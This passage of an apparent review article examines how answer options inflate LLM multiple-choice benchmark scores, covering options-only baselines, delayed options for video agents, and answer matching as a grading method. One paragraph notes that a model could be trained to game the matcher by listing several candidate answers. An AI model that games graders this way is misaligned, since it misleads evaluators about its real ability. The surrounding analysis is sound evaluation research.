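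The researchers then tested whether seeing the options early helped a model more than the options alone could. They subtracted the options-only score from the ordinary score, subtracted 25 percentage points from the delayed score, and compared the results. For example, a model with an ordinary score of 90%, an options-only score of 35% and a delayed score of 70% has 55 points left from its ordinary score and 45 from its delayed score, so it gained 10 points from seeing the options early. All but one of the models compared showed a gain, and the Qwen3 models gained the most.

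This subtraction is conservative. A model that knew every answer would score 100% both ways, but if it also scored 35% on options alone, its calculated gain would be −10 points. The single-letter reply can cause an error in the other direction, because models sometimes picked the wrong letter after giving the right free answer. The rate was 0.8% for Llama 3 8B and 67.5% for Qwen2.5 32B. The researchers counted a question as right if the model answered it correctly either freely or by letter, which corrects these cases but not those where the model's reasoning pointed to the correct option, its free answer was slightly off and it then chose the wrong letter.

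The reasoning models that could reason again did better on this combined score than when they saw the options from the start. Having two chances at each question helps explain the result, but an auditor still shouldn't assume that delaying the options is enough to stop a model from using them.

### "None of the above" and harder distractors

In another condition, Raman and colleagues replaced one option in every item with "No other option is correct". In four-option items, this statement replaced the key a quarter of the time and a distractor otherwise. When the models saw only the options, the replacement reduced the reasoning models' lead over the others from 12.6 points to 5.3.

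The cues may still have been present despite the drop. Reasoning models chose the new option 56% of the time, apparently because many of them treated the question as a possible trick. A model that always chose this option would score 25%, so a strong preference for it pulls a model's score towards chance, whatever cues the other options contain.

With the question visible, reasoning models that saw these options after their first round of reasoning scored 2 to 15 points lower than on ordinary items, which the paper takes as evidence that they had been using the text of the correct option. But the 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 chose "none" on only 58% of the items where that was correct. If those were a quarter of all items, this mistake alone could lower its score by about 10 points. The paper also argues that most reasoning models choose "none" selectively, when their own answer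 matches no other option. That fits DeepSeek R1, which was right 85% of the time when it chose "none", but not QwQ-32B, which was right only 21% of the time.

Harder distractors didn't reliably solve the problem either. On options alone, nearly all models without built-in reasoning scored lower on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU after correction for chance, but most still solved about 5% to 10% of the MMLU-Pro items. The two Mistral models scored higher on MMLU-Pro. Reasoning models gained more from MMLU-Pro's options than the other models did from MMLU's. So the longer lists made cues harder to use for most prompted models, even though the trained options-only classifier showed a larger leak in MMLU-Pro. This comparison doesn't test whether harder distractors narrow the gap between ordinary and free-response scores, because the prompts left out the questions.

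Several math and programming benchmarks instead used wrong answers from 60 open models as distractors. Options-only scores on these benchmarks were sometimes below chance, probably because other models' mistakes looked plausible. As with Ovcharov's replacement distractors, a score below chance means that the cue now favors wrong options.

### Video agents that see the options late

Piercy and colleagues applied the idea to six video benchmarks. With only the questions and options, Gemini 3.6 Flash beat chance on all six, by 6 to 28 points, and kept about half of its full accuracy on average. A black screen in place of the video gave similar results.

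The options are only one reason for this. One question asks what color coat Melania Trump wore to a meeting in Helsinki, which a model may remember from news reports and so answer without the options. Another asks how someone worked with clay and a clay mould, and a model can answer it by matching the question to the only option that mentions a clay mould.

The researchers then used their method, option-delayed replay, to test three agents that search a video over many steps. Two are published systems, and the third is a proprietary system called Gaia.

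1. The agent answers the question without seeing any options, and the program records every step.
2. The program restores the agent's notes and messages from halfway through the run or from the end, and adds the options.
3. From halfway, the agent can continue searching. From the end, it can only pick an option.

The table shows Gaia's results. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the free answers from 0 to 100, and scores of at least 80 counted as right. In the "matched" column, a language model picked the option closest to the free answer.

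| Benchmark | No video, options visible | Free response | Free response, matched to an option | Options at the last step | Options from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-QA | 42.2% | 55.5% | 78.4% | 85.5% | 85.5% |
| EgoSchema | 44.4% | 18.2% | 72.8% | 80.8% | 81.0% |
| LVBench | 38.3% | 58.7% | 67.8% | 79.2% | 82.3% |
| QBench-Video | 42.7% | 51.6% | 60.8% | 65.6% | 68.3% |
| Perception Test | 37.2% | 64.1% | 73.6% | 78.9% | 80.6% |
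| Video-MME v2 | 27.7% | 41.6% | 47.2% | 66.6% | 67.8% |

When all three agents saw the options only at the last step, their scores on the six benchmarks stayed within 3.4 points of their ordinary multiple-choice scores. The agents therefore hardly needed the options to guide their search. Most of the gap between free-response and multiple-choice scores arose when the agents chose an answer and when the judge graded it.

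Grading seems especially important on EgoSchema, whose options are often whole sentences about what someone did. Matching the free answers to the options raised Gaia's score from 18.2% to 72.8% without changing the answers. Some of these matches may be lucky, since the matcher can pick the right option for a vague answer. On Video-MME v2, matching recovered only 6 of the 26 points lost, while letting the agent choose from the options recovered 25.

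The size of the gap also depends on the judge's pass mark. Averaged over all systems and both judges, scores were 13 points higher on ordinary multiple choice than on free response with a pass mark of 50, 29 points higher with 80, and 42 with 90. The two judges also disagreed by up to 11.9 points on the same answers. A gap between formats is hard to interpret when it depends this much on the grading.

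Withholding the options until the last step didn't make the final choice independent of shortcuts, because the agent still compares the options at that step. Gaia could answer 44% of EgoSchema's questions without any video. Replay tests only whether the options influenced the search.

This also makes the results easier to reconcile with those of Raman and colleagues, who found that text models did much better when given the options. The video agents could consult their notes and the options together before choosing, like the reasoning models that were allowed to reason again. A model can also work backwards from an option in a text question, for example by substituting a number into an equation, whereas a video agent still has to find the relevant scene.

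Showing the options halfway raised the score of one published agent, Deep Video Discovery, on two benchmarks and lowered it on one by more than sampling error would explain. The options also changed which tools an agent used next, with searches for clips rising from 4.0% to 10.1% of actions, but the agent didn't stop earlier or look at different parts of the video.

### Answer matching

Chandak and colleagues propose answer matching, a way to grade free answers without returning to the options. The tested model sees only the question and writes an answer. A second model then receives the question, that answer and the reference answer, and decides whether the two answers mean the same thing. Matching is easier than judging an answer without a reference, because the matcher doesn't have to solve the question.

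To compare grading methods, they measured agreement with Scott's π. If two graders agree on a share P_o of the answers, and on average mark a share m as correct, then

π = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e), where P_e = m² + (1 − m)²

P_e is the agreement expected by chance. Two graders who each accept 60% of the answers and agree on 90% have a P_e of 0.52 and a π of 0.79.

The first test used the hardest questions in MATH, a set of competition problems whose free-form answers a program can reliably check. The table shows how well each method agreed with that program on Qwen2.5 7B's answers.

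| Method | Scott's π |
|---|---|
| Answer matching, DeepSeek V3 | 0.98 |
| Answer matching, Qwen3 1.7B | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek V3 as judge, without the reference | 0.72 |
| Model judges each option separately as true or false | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Most probable option, with no options shown | 0.07 |

The figure for multiple choice is low because the model often got different questions right in the two formats, not because multiple choice grades letters badly. Guessing explains only a small part of this. The model answered about 52% of the questions correctly without options. If it had kept those right answers and guessed among four options on the rest, π would have been about 0.75.

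Most benchmarks have no program that can check free answers, so the researchers also graded about 800 answers from each of MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond by hand. The best matchers agreed with a human grader about as well as a second human did, and even small Qwen3 models came close. Judges without a reference answer did worse, and more than 80% of the strongest judges' errors were wrong answers they had accepted. On GPQA-Diamond, removing the options lowered scores by more than 20 points across models, and the best model scored 60%.

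Answer matching doesn't have to cost more than multiple choice. The models wrote longer replies when they saw options, because they often solved the question first and then went through the options if their answer wasn't listed. The savings from shorter free answers roughly offset the cost of running the matcher.

### What free response costs

Without their options, many questions make no sense or allow too many answers. Chandak and colleagues used DeepSeek V3 to filter MMLU-Pro, which left about 5,500 of 12,000 questions. Human annotators then reviewed a subject-balanced sample of 800 and judged that only 493 were specific enough and had a single correct answer. Together, these steps suggest that only about 28% of MMLU-Pro is suitable for free response. GPQA-Diamond was not filtered before annotation, and 126 of its 198 questions remained afterward.

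Raman and colleagues' word filters kept 7,130 MMLU-Pro questions, or 59%, about twice as many. Their final check for gradable answers removed more questions, but some of those left probably had several good answers, which would lower the free-response score for reasons unrelated to shortcuts.

Removing unsuitable questions also changes the subject mix. In the human-checked version of MMLU-Pro, the share of questions from law, psychology and history fell, while the share from subjects with numerical answers rose. An auditor should therefore compare both formats on the same remaining questions, and never compare a free-response score on the subset with a multiple-choice score on the whole benchmark.

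A benchmark can keep a question with several valid answers if it lists all of them as references. Listing them is easy when a disease has three accepted names but hard when a question asks for a reasonable treatment. The method doesn't suit tasks such as translation or proof writing, where nobody can list every good answer.

The matcher can also make mistakes, particularly if a developer trains a model to exploit it, which Chandak and colleagues didn't test. Their prompt allows a response to contain more than the reference, including "additional possible correct answers", so a model might earn credit by listing several candidates. Telling the tested model to give one final answer, and rejecting lists, would make this harder. Chandak and colleagues suggest reporting multiple-choice scores as well, so that a high score only under the matcher would look suspicious.

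A grader can't correct for a wrong reference answer. When Piercy and colleagues had annotators recheck LVBench, the correct answer changed on 313 of the 1,530 answerable questions. Using the corrected keys raised Gaia's ordinary score from 82.2% to 86.3% and its matched free-response score from 66.9% to 70.5%, so the gap between them changed little, from 15.3 to 15.8 percentage points.

### Whether a gap shows a shortcut

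The main objection to treating the gap as a measure of cheating is that using the options can be a real skill. Someone who can't recall a drug's name may still recognize it and know why the alternatives are dangerous. Balepur and colleagues also consider some strategies for answering without the question less problematic than others. Raman and colleagues reply that people seldom give models a list of answers, citing a study in which only 7.2% of user requests resembled multiple-choice tasks. This is a good reason not to use multiple-choice scores to predict how well a model will answer ordinary questions, but it doesn't make every use of the options a shortcut.

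Options can also make a model miss a question it would otherwise answer correctly. In *LongAudioSpan* (2026), a benchmark of long recordings, five models answered the same questions with and without options. They were right only with options in 19% of cases and only without them in 6%. Neither figure includes the 39% of free answers that were partly right. On one summary question, all five models gave the right answer freely, but four chose a more dramatic distractor when shown the options. Such gains and losses can cancel out in the overall scores, so equal scores don't prove that the options had no effect.

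In *ClinEdge* (2026), seven models answered six medical cases with and without options. Of the 42 pass-or-fail verdicts, ten went from fail to pass without the options, and six went from pass to fail. The paper says the format effect is real because the confidence interval for the share of changed verdicts, 25% to 53%, excludes zero. But that share can't be negative, and some verdicts would probably change if the models answered the same version twice. One case about a worn spine is more convincing, since only one model passed it with options and all seven passed it without.

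The gap between scores with and without options also depends on the benchmark and the model. In *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), five models averaged 9.2 points higher with options on MMLU, but all five scored higher without options on BBQ, a test of social bias. On a test of whether models resist agreeing with a user's mistaken view, the gap ranged from 2.9 points for GPT-5.2 to 32.9 for Claude Opus. The paper notes that these gaps combine changes in the models' answers with any bias in the grader.

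Some users of a benchmark care only about which model is better, and rankings may survive a change of format. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots on 850 pairs of news questions. Free response lowered accuracy by 16% to 17% on average, but the chatbots kept the same order. They were already far apart, at 69% to 96% in the main multiple-choice test, and the weaker ones lost the most without options. Removing the options therefore widened the existing gaps, which rarely changes a ranking.

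Other rankings changed much more. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) compared multiple-choice and free-response rankings on three sets of questions about images. Kendall's τ between the rankings was 0.67 and 0.52 on two sets and only 0.09 on the third, which indicates almost no agreement. Showing each model its own free answer before it picked an option didn't reliably restore the free-response ranking. Chandak and colleagues also found significant changes among 17 models on MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, with several proprietary chat models rising and some open models falling. An auditor therefore can't assume that a ranking will stay the same without the options, especially among models with similar scores.

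Another approach keeps the options but makes the model justify its choice. *Rethinking MCQ Benchmarks* required 21 models to explain their answer and every option, and scores fell by 10 to 45 points. Requiring a good explanation as well as a correct choice can only lower a score, so the drop may come from lucky choices, poor explanations of sound choices, or a strict grader.

To look for shortcuts within the gap, an auditor can take the items that a model gets right only with the options, and show it those options without the question. If the model picks the correct option on about 25% of these four-option items, the gap probably comes from something that needs the question, such as checking each option against it. If it picks the correct option on 60%, the options alone are enough to identify many of the answers, and the items it got right this way are the ones to read first.
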